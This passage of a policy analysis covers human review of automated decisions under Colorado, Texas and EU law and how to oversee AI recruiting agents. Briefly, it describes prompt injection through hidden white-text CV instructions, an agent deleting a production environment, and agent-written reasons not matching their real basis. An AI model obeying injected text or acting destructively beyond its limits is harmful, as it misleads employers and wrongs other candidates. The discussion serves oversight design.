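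Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 seeded errors, a catch rate of 75%. Another 60 cases would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, runs from roughly 63% to 84%, so the reviewers might miss as few as one error in six or more than one in three. If the deployer had set a pass mark of 80%, this test would not show whether their true catch rate met it.

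If reviewers catch all 60 errors, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%, because reviewers who miss one error in 20 on average would catch all 60 almost 5% of the time. In a system that produces 50 wrong denials a month, a 5% miss rate would leave two or three uncorrected each month.

These intervals apply to the group that took the test and to errors like the ones in it. If 12 reviewers handle five seeded cases each, a reviewer who catches all five might still miss up to 45% of errors in the long run, so it would be unfair to rank individuals on the test, though it can support a statement about the team. A good average is also possible when reviewers miss every error of one type. If the test has four types of error and 15 cases of each, reviewers could score 45 out of 60 by catching every error of three types and none of the fourth.

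The test must also include sound refusals, or a reviewer who reverses everything will score 100%. For appeals, this means mixing justified requests with unjustified ones. With 60 of each, the deployer would get both figures that distinguished the two reviewers with identical override rates.

A good score may also come from easy tests, because planted errors can be more obvious than a system's own. The best planted errors are copies of mistakes the system has made, such as those uncovered by earlier appeals or a blind second review. A manager who wants a good result will prefer glaring errors, or will announce the week of the test. Repeating the test and reporting only the best round also inflates the score. A team that catches 75% of errors on average has about a 9% chance of scoring 50 or more out of 60 in one round, but about a 36% chance of doing so at least once in five. The tester should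 fix the number of rounds in advance and report all of them.

None of the laws requires seeded cases or sets a pass mark. Green proposes that an agency should show that its human review works before adopting an algorithm. To do that, the agency would need to run a test like this one before the system decides anything about real people.

### Why reviewed cases are not a random sample

If a deployer reviews decisions only on request, those reviews can mislead it about the whole system, because the people who ask are not typical. They understood the decision letter, had time to reply and thought they had a case. Someone with three years of bank statements is more likely to ask than someone with the same payment record and no documents.

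The lender in the earlier example refuses 10,000 applications a month and receives 200 requests for review. Its reviewers overturn 50 of those refusals, or 25%. If the lender applied that rate to all its refusals, it would estimate that 2,500 a month were wrong. If it then drew 200 files at random from the 9,800 unchallenged refusals and careful reviewers found ten wrong, or 5%, that would suggest about 490 wrong refusals among the unchallenged ones, with a 95% interval from roughly 270 to 880. If all 50 reversals were right, the appeals process corrected about 9% of the lender's wrong refusals, though the reviewers may have done excellent work on every file they saw.

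The bias can also run the other way and make the system look better than it is. Applicants cannot complain about a flaw they cannot see, so a formula that undervalues a whole group might generate few requests. Changes in the override rate over time are equally hard to interpret. If the lender writes a clearer letter and twice as many people ask for a review, many of the new requests may be weak, which would lower the override rate even though the reviewers are working as before.

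Comparisons between reviewers have the same problem when a manager sends the complicated files to the most experienced reviewer. Assigning files at random solves it at no cost, if each reviewer is competent to handle any of them.

### Costs and objections

A reasonable objection to seeded cases is that they deceive staff. Reviewers who discover that an anxious letter from a rejected tenant was invented may start to doubt genuine letters, which would be worse than having no test. The deployer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers in advance that some cases are tests, then identifying and explaining each one after the reviewer has decided it. It should use the results to improve training and the screen before using them to discipline anyone, because reviewers who fear punishment will spend their time looking for test cases.

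Testing may also amount to the steering that Colorado's August draft forbade. If every seeded case is a wrong refusal, reviewers will learn that management wants reversals, even though the test is meant to reward correct answers. This is another reason to include sound refusals in equal numbers.

Test cases must not affect real people. An invented refusal could trigger an automatic letter or an entry in someone's credit record, and a real file with altered details still contains somebody's personal data. Fictional applicants are safer, but making them convincing takes work.

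A more fundamental difficulty is that many decisions have no agreed right answer. Two sensible managers can disagree about whether an applicant deserved an interview. The tester can give draft cases to a panel of three and drop the ones on which they split. If the panel disagrees on 20 of 80, the remaining 60 are the clearest. The score then measures how well reviewers catch plain mistakes, such as a stranger's eviction or an ignored document, and probably overstates how well they handle matters of judgement. Plain mistakes are still worth testing because an applicant has the strongest complaint when a reviewer misses one.

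Crenshaw fairly complains that the Colorado department published no quantitative analysis of what its rules would cost businesses. Supporters of testing should give figures too. At 45 minutes each, reviewing 60 seeded errors and 60 sound refusals would take 90 hours. The lender with 200 requests a month spends about 1,800 hours a year on reviews, so an annual test would add 5%, plus the time to write the cases. Reviewing the random sample of 200 unchallenged refusals would take another 150 hours. A national lender could manage this, but the same people handle real requests, so it would have to plan for the extra hours to stay within Colorado's 45-day limit.

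Small deployers, which Colorado's act also covers, cannot run such tests alone. A landlord with 12 requests a year would need five years to accumulate 60. Developers could supply test files with their products. Ogletree Deakins, a US employment law firm, notes that employers rely on developers' information when they choose a tool, and the August draft already called for developers to provide instructions on monitoring. But reviewers would soon recognize a shared set of files, and a developer has little reason to include the errors its own product makes most often.

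For a deployer this small, it is simpler to read every file. Twelve files at 45 minutes each take nine hours, so someone from outside the business could read a whole year's reviews in little more than a working day, with no sampling error to calculate. The landlord only has to keep the files complete, including the letters and statements applicants sent and whatever the reviewer wrote at the time.

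## What a regulator can demand and prove

Suppose the Denver landlord's manager had upheld the refusal without opening the renter's bank statements. The renter would get a letter from the landlord saying that a person had reviewed her case, and she would have no way to check. Somebody would have to obtain the landlord's records or question the manager, and then show that the manager's carelessness broke a law.

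### Colorado: one enforcer

The renter can complain to the attorney general, but she cannot sue the landlord under the 2026 act. The Colorado General Assembly made the act's duties on disclosure, records and review "enforceable exclusively by the attorney general". District attorneys, who can normally bring cases under the state's consumer protection law, cannot enforce these duties either.

The attorney general's broad investigative powers come from that older law. With reasonable cause to suspect a violation, the office can demand a written statement under oath, copy documents, issue subpoenas and question witnesses. It could therefore ask the manager what the bank statements showed, and the answer would be a better test of the review than anything in the file.

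The landlord has to keep compliance records for three years after the decision. If the final rules keep the list in the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, those records will also include timestamps and a written justification for each review. Timestamps showing that the manager closed a file after 40 seconds would nearly prove the renter's case.

An investigator would do better to rely on the requirement to consider primary evidence than to try to prove that the manager defaulted to the score. The landlord breached that requirement if nobody opened the statements. If the landlord has no record of the review, that may itself be a violation, so a deployer gains little by keeping poor files.

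#### Sixty days to put it right

If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the office must send the deployer a notice and allow 60 days for a cure before suing. The landlord could cure the renter's complaint by having someone read her statements and decide again. She would get the review she asked for two or three months late, probably after someone else had rented the flat. It is less clear whether the landlord would also have to redo the reviews of people who never complained. The act lets the attorney general judge whether a cure is possible, so the office could presumably insist on redoing those reviews if the failure was systematic.

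The attorney general can skip the cure period if a deployer violated the act knowingly or repeatedly. A company that told its reviewers to uphold every decision would have trouble claiming the 60-day cure period. Crenshaw asked the department to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected ones, so that isolated errors would not count. That definition is reasonable for one careless review, but reviewers who rubber-stamp decisions usually do so habitually, and a regulator who sees only one complaint can easily mistake the habit for an isolated error.

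The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. The same subsection requires the attorney general to report each January, starting in 2028, on how many actions the office filed and how many cure periods it offered. This requirement expires too, so the legislature will apparently receive only two reports. Neither has to include how many reviews took place or how many refusals reviewers reversed.

#### Penalties and staff

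A violation is a deceptive trade practice. Colorado's consumer law allows a penalty of up to $20,000 for each consumer, or up to $50,000 if the consumer is 60 or older. A lender that rubber-stamped 500 reviews could in theory owe $10 million, though a court would be unlikely to impose the maximum for every violation.

The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of an extra post, or about 832 hours in a full year. The national lender in the earlier examples handles 2,400 requests for review a year. Reading all those files at 15 minutes each would take 600 hours, nearly three quarters of the new post's hours. An investigator could read a random sample of 100 in 25 hours and learn a good deal, and the department can also use its existing consumer protection staff. Even so, the department will have to choose its cases carefully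 and may not pursue a complaint from just one renter.

### Texas: questions without a duty behind them

TRAIGA requires the attorney general to put a complaint form online for consumers. A renter in Dallas could use it, but a rejected job applicant might not be able to, because the definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in an employment context.

TRAIGA doesn't forbid confirming a refusal without reading the file, so the renter's complaint would have to allege an actual violation of the act, such as intentional discrimination. The attorney general could then issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information before any lawsuit.

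The Texas Legislature listed eight items the demand may cover. Four are "high-level" descriptions of the system's purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring, which a landlord could provide in two pages without mentioning any applicant. Two other items are more useful. One is "any metrics" the landlord uses to evaluate the system's performance, which might include an override rate. The other is any further relevant documentation reasonably needed for the investigation, which could include individual review files. But TRAIGA doesn't require the landlord to measure anything or keep any files, so there may be no metrics or files to produce.

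Even if the manager admitted to following the score without thinking, that would not establish a breach, because the discrimination ban requires intent and the manager was only careless. Proof that nobody really reviewed the application might even help the landlord, who could argue that the applicant's race was therefore never considered. That argument would be weaker if the landlord knew that the score excluded a protected group and kept using it for that reason.

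If the attorney general did find a violation, the landlord would have 60 days to cure it, document how, and change its policies to prevent a repeat. The penalties for an uncured violation fall into bands:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for breaking a promise made in the cure statement;
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the court finds incurable;
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

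If the attorney general recommends it, a licensed business that a court has found in violation can also lose its licence or have to pay a state agency up to $100,000. The act presumes that the defendant used reasonable care, and it protects a defendant who discovers the violation through testing or through feedback from someone "who believes a violation has occurred". On a literal reading, a landlord who discovers the violation through the renter's own complaint could use that defence.

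Texas may have a better case under an older consumer law. If the landlord told the renter that a specialist had studied her application when nobody had, the attorney general could treat the statement as deceptive without relying on TRAIGA. The office would have to prove only that no review took place, not that a review was poor.

### The EU: access to the system

Under the EU AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe someone has broken it can complain to the national market surveillance authority. The authority has to take the complaint into account but does not have to rule on it. The applicant whom the Lyon employer's tool ranked 212th could complain in 2028 that the recruiters just followed the ranking. If she complained in December 2026, the human oversight duties would not yet apply.

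This authority could obtain far more information about how the software works than its American counterparts could. The provider must give it full access to the technical documentation and to the data used for training and testing. The authority can demand source code if it cannot assess compliance from other evidence. EU product law also lets it inspect premises without warning. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, but the employer may delete its logs after six months.

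The authority could use this evidence to show that the tool made recruiters likely to defer to its score. It might find that the screen displayed the score before the CV, or that the provider never tested whether anyone could catch an error at the recommended workload. It could also ask the employer how many CVs each recruiter had to read in a day. But proof that one recruiter ignored the applicant's CV would not establish a breach, because Article 14 concerns the tool's design and Article 26 concerns whether the employer chose competent overseers and supported them. The authority would have to argue that the recruiter's behaviour reflected a failure in how the employer organised the work.

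Providers and deployers that break these duties risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Misleading an authority, for example by claiming that recruiters read all 400 CVs when they did not, can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. If a system breaks the rules and presents a risk, the authority can set a deadline of at most 15 working days to correct it, compared with 60 days in Colorado and Texas.

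The GDPR already gives the applicant a more direct route, since Article 22 depends on whether a person really took part in the decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to shut drivers out of its app after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the review was more than symbolic, partly because it had not explained the staff's qualifications and knowledge.

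The drivers won that point without seeing how Uber conducted the review, because Uber had to prove that the review was real, whereas Colorado's attorney general would have to prove that a review was not real. The August draft put the burden of proof on the deployer only when it claimed that providing a review was not commercially reasonable. Requiring deployers to prove the quality of their reviews as well would probably help a small enforcement team more than requiring them to keep more kinds of records.

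### What a private lawsuit can uncover

A person who sues in an American court gets *discovery*, the right to demand documents from the other side and question its staff under oath before trial. Discovery can cover internal emails, targets and thousands of similar decisions.

The UnitedHealth litigation shows how human review might be exposed as a rubber stamp. The estates of two former patients sued the company, the largest US health insurer, in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a subsidiary's software that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth stopped paying when the estimated period ended, whatever the patient's doctors advised, and told staff to keep stays within 1% of the estimate. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It says the tool is a guide and that its medical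 directors decide under Medicare's rules.

If the 1% target existed, it would be stronger evidence than any timestamp, because a reviewer who must stay within five hours of a 20-day estimate has no real authority to disagree with it. A target like that would probably appear in management emails and performance reviews. A regulator might never think to request those records, and none of the review laws requires a company to keep them.

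The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed, and that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. If so, many wrong denials may have gone unchallenged, though the reversal rate for appealed denials is not an error rate for all denials.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims, largely because federal Medicare law displaces them, but let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. UnitedHealth's policy documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court can examine whether the company did what it promised without judging Medicare's coverage rules. The plaintiffs therefore have a reason to investigate who decided each case, even though no statute on human review applies. An insurer that had made no promise about who would decide might not have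 faced such a claim.

Lawsuits are slow and expensive. This one took 15 months just to get past the motion to dismiss, and few people would start one over a single flat. Lawsuits also give companies a reason not to test their reviewers with seeded cases, because a plaintiff can demand the results. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by limiting how plaintiffs may use voluntary test results, but plaintiffs would then lose some of the best evidence that a review was a sham.

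Colorado's act preserves existing rights to sue, including for discrimination. It also addresses disputes like the one between SafeRent and the landlord, who each blamed the other. In a discrimination case under state law, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to each one's part in the violation. The act voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination, with an exception for developers whose customers misused the tool. But a plaintiff has to prove discrimination, and a careless review of an ordinary application may not involve any.

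| Route | Best evidence of a rubber stamp | Time to cure | Would that evidence establish a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado act | Review records; the reviewer's testimony | 60 days, until 2030 | Yes, if the reviewer ignored the evidence or defaulted to the output |
| Texas, TRAIGA | Metrics and review files, if any exist | 60 days | No, without unlawful intent |
| EU AI Act | System documentation, logs, inspections | Up to 15 working days for a risky system | Only if it reveals a fault in design or staffing |
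| GDPR, Article 22 | The company's failure to show a real human role | None fixed | Yes, if no exception allows the automated decision |
| UnitedHealth lawsuit | Emails, targets and sworn testimony | None | Perhaps, because the policy documents promised human decisions |

### The order that blocks Colorado's investigations

Colorado's attorney general may be unable to use any of these powers when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. xAI sued over the 2024 act on 9 April 2026. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) lists the suit's grounds as free speech, due process, equal protection and the limits on states' power to burden interstate commerce. xAI argued that the rules on algorithmic discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views. Two weeks after xAI sued, the US Justice Department joined the case on its side.

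Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that all three parties then asked the court to pause the case because the legislature might replace the law. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026), dated 27 April, granted the request. Its wording protects every company, not only xAI. The order suspends enforcement of the 2024 act and its replacement and bars "the initiation of an investigation", so the attorney general cannot even ask a landlord for its review records.

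The order covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has 28 days from the "final adoption" of the rules to make that request. The deadline would be 17 December if the 28 days run from the attorney general's adoption on 19 November, or later if they run from the date the rules become final.

If the court ruled on 1 March 2027, the protection would end on 15 March. If the Denver landlord never sent the disclosure due on 3 February, the attorney general could not pursue that failure. But a sham review completed on 27 March, the landlord's deadline for finishing the review, would not be protected. If the court instead ruled on 1 April, both violations would be protected. The order has no provision allowing the attorney general to pursue protected violations later if xAI loses.

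xAI's original arguments fit the new act less well. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that the replacement removed many of the disputed provisions, including the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, which may make some or all of the claims moot. A duty to have someone read a renter's bank statements doesn't push a model towards any viewpoint. xAI could still object that the required explanations compel speech, but that would be a narrower case. If it does win an injunction, the relief may protect only xAI, because the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that reach beyond the parties in June 2025. The agreed order could thus turn out to shield more companies than a victory would.

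Once the order ends, the attorney general's priorities will matter more. The office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations," which would cover a landlord that instructs its reviewers to uphold every refusal, but probably not one whose overworked manager skims the files. Crenshaw wants the department to write the policy into the rules. This is somewhat urgent because Attorney General Phil Weiser's final term ends in January 2027, and his successor can choose different priorities.

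### Federal attempts to override state laws

The Justice Department's intervention was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the order set up an AI Litigation Task Force and the administration followed it in March 2026 with a National AI Legislative Framework. Neither the order nor the framework cancels a state law. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue, but only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can override a state statute.

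*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July on a federal proposal that still singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, two months after the state repealed it. A rule against that kind of ban might leave a duty of human review in place, but a broad moratorium on state AI laws would affect that duty too. According to EPIC, Colorado Governor Polis supported the ten-year moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, while Weiser was among the 40 attorneys general who opposed it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

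*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) surveyed the state rules on 8 October, when there was still no federal AI law, and described enforcement in Colorado as still suspended. The suspension does not change the act's start date, so deployers in Colorado will owe their applicants a real review from 1 January, whether or not the attorney general can investigate those deployers by then.

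## Applying review to AI agents

Each review described so far starts from an identifiable decision, such as the refusal in the Denver landlord's letter. An AI agent may never produce one. It pursues a goal through a series of actions that it chooses itself, and a person can lose an opportunity along the way without learning that they were considered. Employers may also get agents without seeking them out. Staney notes that OpenAI turned on its Dots agents by default for business customers at the start of December 2026, describing them as assistants that "can take on ongoing responsibilities".

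### One search and 600 people

Suppose an engineering firm in Denver wants to hire two electrical designers and gives the search to an AI recruiting agent on Friday evening, 8 January 2027. Over the weekend the agent searches the firm's files on past applicants and a professional networking site. It opens 600 profiles and writes a two-line note on each. On Monday morning it messages 60 people and passes over the other 540. By that night 24 have replied. The firm has 12 interview slots, and the agent has already given them to the first 12 who replied. It sends nothing more to the other 12. A manager interviews the first 12 and hires two of them on 26 February.

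The agent in this search filled a calendar in the order in which answers arrived. The 12 designers who replied late lost their chance, though no step rejected them. This order was a sensible way to schedule, but it favored designers who sit at desks over those who spend the day on building sites and tend to answer in the evening. Someone checking the agent's actions one at a time would probably have approved them all.

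The 540 lost out because the agent never sent a message, and a log of its actions may not record that omission. One of them is a designer with nine years' experience whose best work is in a portfolio linked from her profile. The agent did not open the link, and its note on her reads "no evidence of commercial projects". If she gets a review, the reviewer may start from that note.

### Which step is the decision?

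The Colorado General Assembly defined a consequential decision as a "decision, determination, or action" about a consumer that relates to, among other things, selection for a job. When the agent assessed the designer's profile and passed her over, it made a determination about her, even though it took no further action. This is harder to say of people whose profiles the agent never opened. If the site listed 3,000 designers and the agent stopped after opening 600 profiles, it made no determination about the other 2,400, unless it opened the profiles in order of predicted fit and so had already scored them all.

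The designer counts as a consumer under the act even though she never applied for the job. The definition covers employees and applicants, as well as anyone whose opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by a business in a consequential decision. She would qualify even if she lived in Utah.

The firm could more plausibly argue that the act would not apply if the agent had read only profiles that anyone could see. The act covers only technology that processes personal data, and it uses the definition in Colorado's general privacy act, which excludes publicly available information. The argument fails for the files on past applicants and for the candidates' replies. Even for the public profiles, a court might find that the agent's note on a person is new personal data, whatever its source.

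The firm could also point to the act's exclusions, which name several things that a recruiting agent does:

| Step | Exclusion the firm might claim | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 600 profiles | Search | Probably, for a plain keyword search; doubtful if the agent ranks people by fit |
| Messaging 60 and passing over 540 | Advertising; administrative routing | Probably not, because this step selects people for a job |
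| Giving 12 slots to the first to reply | Routine scheduling; workflow management | No, because it settles who gets an interview |
| Moving an interview from Tuesday to Thursday | Routine scheduling | Yes, unless the candidate loses the interview as a result |
| Sending a rejection that the manager has decided on | Communication of decisions | Yes, for the message but not for the decision |

The exclusions for scheduling, routing, triage and workflow management do not cover steps that materially influence selection. The exclusion for advertising, marketing and search has no such condition, so a firm could describe nearly all of the agent's work as search and advertising. However, the legislature seems to have had online shops and search engines in mind, because the exclusion lists these words beside product recommendations and content moderation. If "search" included searching for employees,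 the exclusion would exempt much of the ranking that the act expressly covers.

The presumption of influence in Colorado's rules may not help the 540 people who were passed over. The August draft's version would have covered them because it applied to output that screened what the decision-maker saw. The adopted version applies only if the deployer reviewed the output, and nobody at the firm read the notes on these people. But the attorney general could make the case without the presumption, because the agent's assessment was the only factor in passing them over and so almost certainly mattered.

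### When the 30 days begin

A deployer must send its disclosure within 30 days of "making the decision". The deadline is 10 February if the agent made the decision about the designer on 11 January, but 28 March if the firm made it by filling the job on 26 February.

It seems better to count from the day a person lost any realistic chance. For the late repliers, and probably for the designer as well, that was 11 January, when the interview slots ran out. The August draft also supports the earlier date, because it treated failing to reach the interview list as an adverse outcome in itself. The firm could defend the later date by arguing that the agent might have gone back to the 540 if too few people had replied. But the firm could then keep a search open indefinitely, with the agent looking again every week, and never owe anyone a disclosure.

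The firm may not know how to reach the people it has to tell. The August rules drafted by the Colorado Department of Law rely on a consumer's last known email or postal address, which a networking profile may not show. The act also requires a notice before a deployer uses the technology. A prominent public notice at "points of consumer interaction" is enough, but the designer had no interaction with the firm. She would see a notice on its careers page only if she happened to visit. The agent could add a notice to its messages, but it sent those only to the 60 people it had chosen.

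Sending 552 disclosures, to the 540 and the 12 late repliers, would cost the firm little. If one recipient in 50 asked for a review and each review took 45 minutes, the reviews would take about eight hours in total. The firm would have more difficulty explaining what happened.

### Evidence that the agent collected

A reviewer in Colorado must consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The agent's note on the designer is output, so rereading it would not meet this requirement. Her profile is primary evidence, and so is her portfolio, which was available to anyone who clicked the link. Even a conscientious reviewer who works only from the file the agent assembled could miss the portfolio for the same reason the agent did.

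Reviewing the late repliers' cases requires different evidence. A reviewer could read one of their CVs carefully, agree that the person was well qualified, and still not learn why they got no interview. The reason is when the applicants replied and the order in which the agent filled the slots, and only a log of the search contains both.

If an agent questions candidates, the transcript is primary evidence of what they wrote, but it may omit relevant experience because the agent chose the questions. The agent might ask whether a candidate has five years' experience with a particular design program, receive the answer "four", and never ask about a similar program the candidate has used for ten. The act does not clearly require the reviewer to call the candidate, although a short call would often settle the matter.

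Candidates can also tamper with what an agent reads. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, cites research on *prompt injection*, in which text in a document or web page redirects the agent reading it. An applicant could put an instruction in white letters on a white background telling the agent to recommend them. A reviewer would see an ordinary CV and the agent's enthusiastic note. To find the cause, the firm would need to have kept the text as the agent received it. Keeping this text is also useful because people edit their profiles.

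The August draft gave firms a strong reason to keep such records, because a deployer did not comply with the disclosure duty if it could not explain how its tool influenced a decision or how the tool used the person's data. An agent's written reasons would only partly satisfy this duty, because the agent generates them too and they may not match what determined its choice. The draft also helped people dispute information that an agent had found elsewhere. If the deployer had not received the information from the person and had no documents to support it, the person's statement that it was wrong was enough. The designer could use this rule to dispute "no evidence of commercial projects", provided the note counts as a fact, because the right of correction does not cover opinions.

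Business groups also object to a rule in the October draft that required deployers to name their sources of personal data and presumed that they knew the sources their vendors used. Crenshaw calls this infeasible for companies with complex supply chains and proposes that they disclose only categories, such as "public records". The objection is fairly weak for an agent that reads websites, since software can record every address it visits. It is stronger when the agent buys a profile from a data broker that does not reveal its sources.

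The documentation that developers owe may also be missing in such cases. The act treats the maker of a component as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for use in covered technology, but not if somebody integrated the component without the maker's actual knowledge. An agent that picks its own tools could use a translation service or a people-search site whose owner does not know it is being used to choose electrical designers. The owner would not have to tell the firm about the tool's limitations, so the reviewer would have no such documentation to read.

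### Approving a batch in California

Now suppose the firm is in Sacramento and large enough for California's regulations to apply. Before sending anything, the agent shows a recruiter the 60 people it would contact, with a reason for each and a button marked "approve all". If pressing the button counts as human involvement, the search falls outside the rules.

Zweifel-Keegan's test requires the recruiter to analyse the output and any other relevant information. Pressing the button after ten seconds would fail. Spending half an hour on the list, opening some of the profiles and crossing out names might pass. But the agent favoured those 60 people, and they don't need to be protected from receiving a message. If the screen doesn't show the other 540, the recruiter has had no part in passing them over. The recruiter would need nine hours to take part in those decisions, at one minute per person.

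The recruiter could instead approve a rule in advance, such as excluding anyone without an electrical licence. If the agent only looks up licence numbers in a public register, it is reasonable to say that a person made the decision and the software did the clerical work. This is less convincing for a rule like "has substantial commercial experience", because the agent must judge who meets it. California's test also requires a person to analyse the output, which does not yet exist when the recruiter approves the rule.

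The firm might also argue that California's rules cover only the "provision or denial" of an opportunity and that it denied nothing to people who never asked for a job. This argument is weaker in Colorado, where the wording includes selection. If California's rules do apply, the firm must also give notice at or before the point of collecting the information it plans to process. This is difficult because an agent that finds someone's profile has usually collected the information before anyone could notify them.

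### Monitoring and stopping at machine speed

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment systems that place targeted job advertisements as well as those that filter applications. A Colorado firm might argue that its state's law does not cover job advertising, but that argument would fail under the EU Act. From December 2027, the provider of a new recruiting agent will have to design it so that people can monitor it and stop it.

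A supervisor cannot watch every action taken by even a modest number of agents. A hundred agents taking 50 actions an hour each, which is slow for software, produce 5,000 actions an hour, or about 83 a minute. If the supervisor takes 12 minutes to notice a problem common to all of them, the agents will have taken another 1,000 actions by then. The provider can still make monitoring useful by displaying figures that a person can interpret, such as the number of replies waiting for an answer or the share of past applicants the agent has passed over. On that Monday afternoon in Denver, a recruiter would have learned more from a line reading "12 replies, no slots left" than from any list of actions.

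The European Commission's text of Article 14 requires a stopped system to reach a "safe state", which is harder for an agent than for a ranking tool. Stopping the recruiting agent at 3 p.m. on Monday would prevent further messages, but the designer would still be passed over and the late repliers would still be unanswered. A safer stop would keep the interviews candidates had confirmed, hold any unsent messages, and mark all other candidates as undecided so that a person could continue the search. The stop also has to cover any processes the agent has started. If the agent has handed 30 messages to a separate email service for overnight delivery, switching off the agent will not stop them.

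Providers can build in automatic stops, for example when an agent sends more than 20 messages in ten minutes. This is sensible at weekends, when nobody is watching. An automatic stop gives a person time to exercise oversight before the agent continues, but it is not human oversight by itself.

### How people supervise agents now

The best data on supervision come from programming, where agents were first widely used. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Like a low override rate, this figure could mean that the requests were reasonable or that users had stopped reading them.

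An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), found that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it. The study does not show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

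Recruiters may find that way of working harder than programmers do, because a programmer can run the code and see it fail, but a recruiter sees no sign of failure when an agent does not contact a good designer.

People can also approve a plan before the agent starts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people who used agents for everyday tasks such as booking flights. Involving people helped in some conditions, but plans that only looked plausible easily misled them. A recruiting plan to "contact the best matches and fill the interview slots promptly" would look plausible to most managers, and that is what went wrong in Denver.

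### Where to place the review

Approving every action of those 100 agents, at 30 seconds per action, would take people 150,000 seconds for each hour of the agents' work, or about 42 reviewers working without a break. Thirty seconds is also too short to open a portfolio. The firm therefore has to choose which actions people review.

The firm could require approval only for messages, bookings and rejections. For agents in general, this might take little time. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of the actions it examined were irreversible, such as emailing a customer. At that rate, 100 agents would take 40 irreversible actions an hour, which two people could review at three minutes each. But in the Denver search, about one action in ten was a message or a booking. At that rate, 500 actions an hour would need approval, which would take 25 people.

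The greater weakness is that the agent requests approval only when it tries to do something. Passing over the designer required no action, so it would never have triggered a request. The firm can fix this by making the agent ask for permission before it closes a search and include in the request a list of the people it left out.

**Limits fixed in advance.** A rule that half of the interview slots stay open until Wednesday would have protected the candidates who replied late, with almost no downside. Limits work best when separate software enforces them, since an agent can misread a written instruction. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) cites an incident in December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment. Amazon attributed this to misconfigured access controls, which would mean that somebody had set the agent's limits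 too wide. However, a firm has to foresee a problem to set a limit against it, and few people would think of the evening replies before losing good candidates that way.

**Review of the whole record.** A person who reads the full record after a search can see patterns that no single action shows. Reading it takes 20 hours, at two minutes for each of 600 people. If each of the 100 agents ran one such search a week, the firm would need 50 full-time reviewers, more than it would need to approve every action. To save time, reviewers could read just the totals for most searches, and might still find that nobody who replied after 5 p.m. got an interview. However, the firm may have already filled the job by the time of the review.

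**Sampling.** Checking 1% of actions at five minutes each would occupy about four people. If one action in 1,000 were wrong, they would find one roughly every 20 hours, and in that time the agents would have taken about 100 wrong actions. Sampling therefore suits common faults better than rare ones. The firm should sample people as well as actions, because the 540 people barely appear in a list of actions. It can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers.

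**A delay can give someone time to undo an agent's action.** For example, a ten-minute hold on messages lets a recruiter cancel one before it is delivered and can't be recalled. Passing over a candidate is unusual because the firm can easily reverse it for weeks, but hardly at all once it has filled the job. A delay is worth little unless someone is assigned to check the agent's work before the delay ends.

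| Design | Would it have helped the late repliers? | Would it have helped the designer? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of messages and bookings | Perhaps, if the screen showed who was still likely to reply | No, because passing her over needed no approval |
| Limits fixed in advance | Yes, with a rule keeping slots open | Only with a rule that the agent must open linked portfolios |
| Review of the whole record | Yes, if it came before the interviews ended | Yes, if the record includes people the agent did not contact |
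| A random sample of 60 of the 540 | No, because they were not among the 540 | One chance in nine |
| A delay before closing the search | Yes, if somebody checked the unanswered replies | Yes, if somebody checked her profile |

For this firm, the most useful combination would be a rule on interview slots, a random sample of the people passed over, and a short delay before the search closes so that reviewing the sample can still affect the outcome. At four minutes a profile, reading 60 would take four hours, so 100 such searches a week would still require ten full-time employees. Firms that adopted agents to save recruiters' time will be tempted to give this review to another AI system.

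### AI help for the reviewer

An AI monitor can read every action, which people cannot. Suppose five of the 5,000 actions each hour are wrong, and a monitor catches four of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 54 actions an hour. Three people could review these at three minutes each, whereas approving all 5,000 at 30 seconds each would take 42 people.

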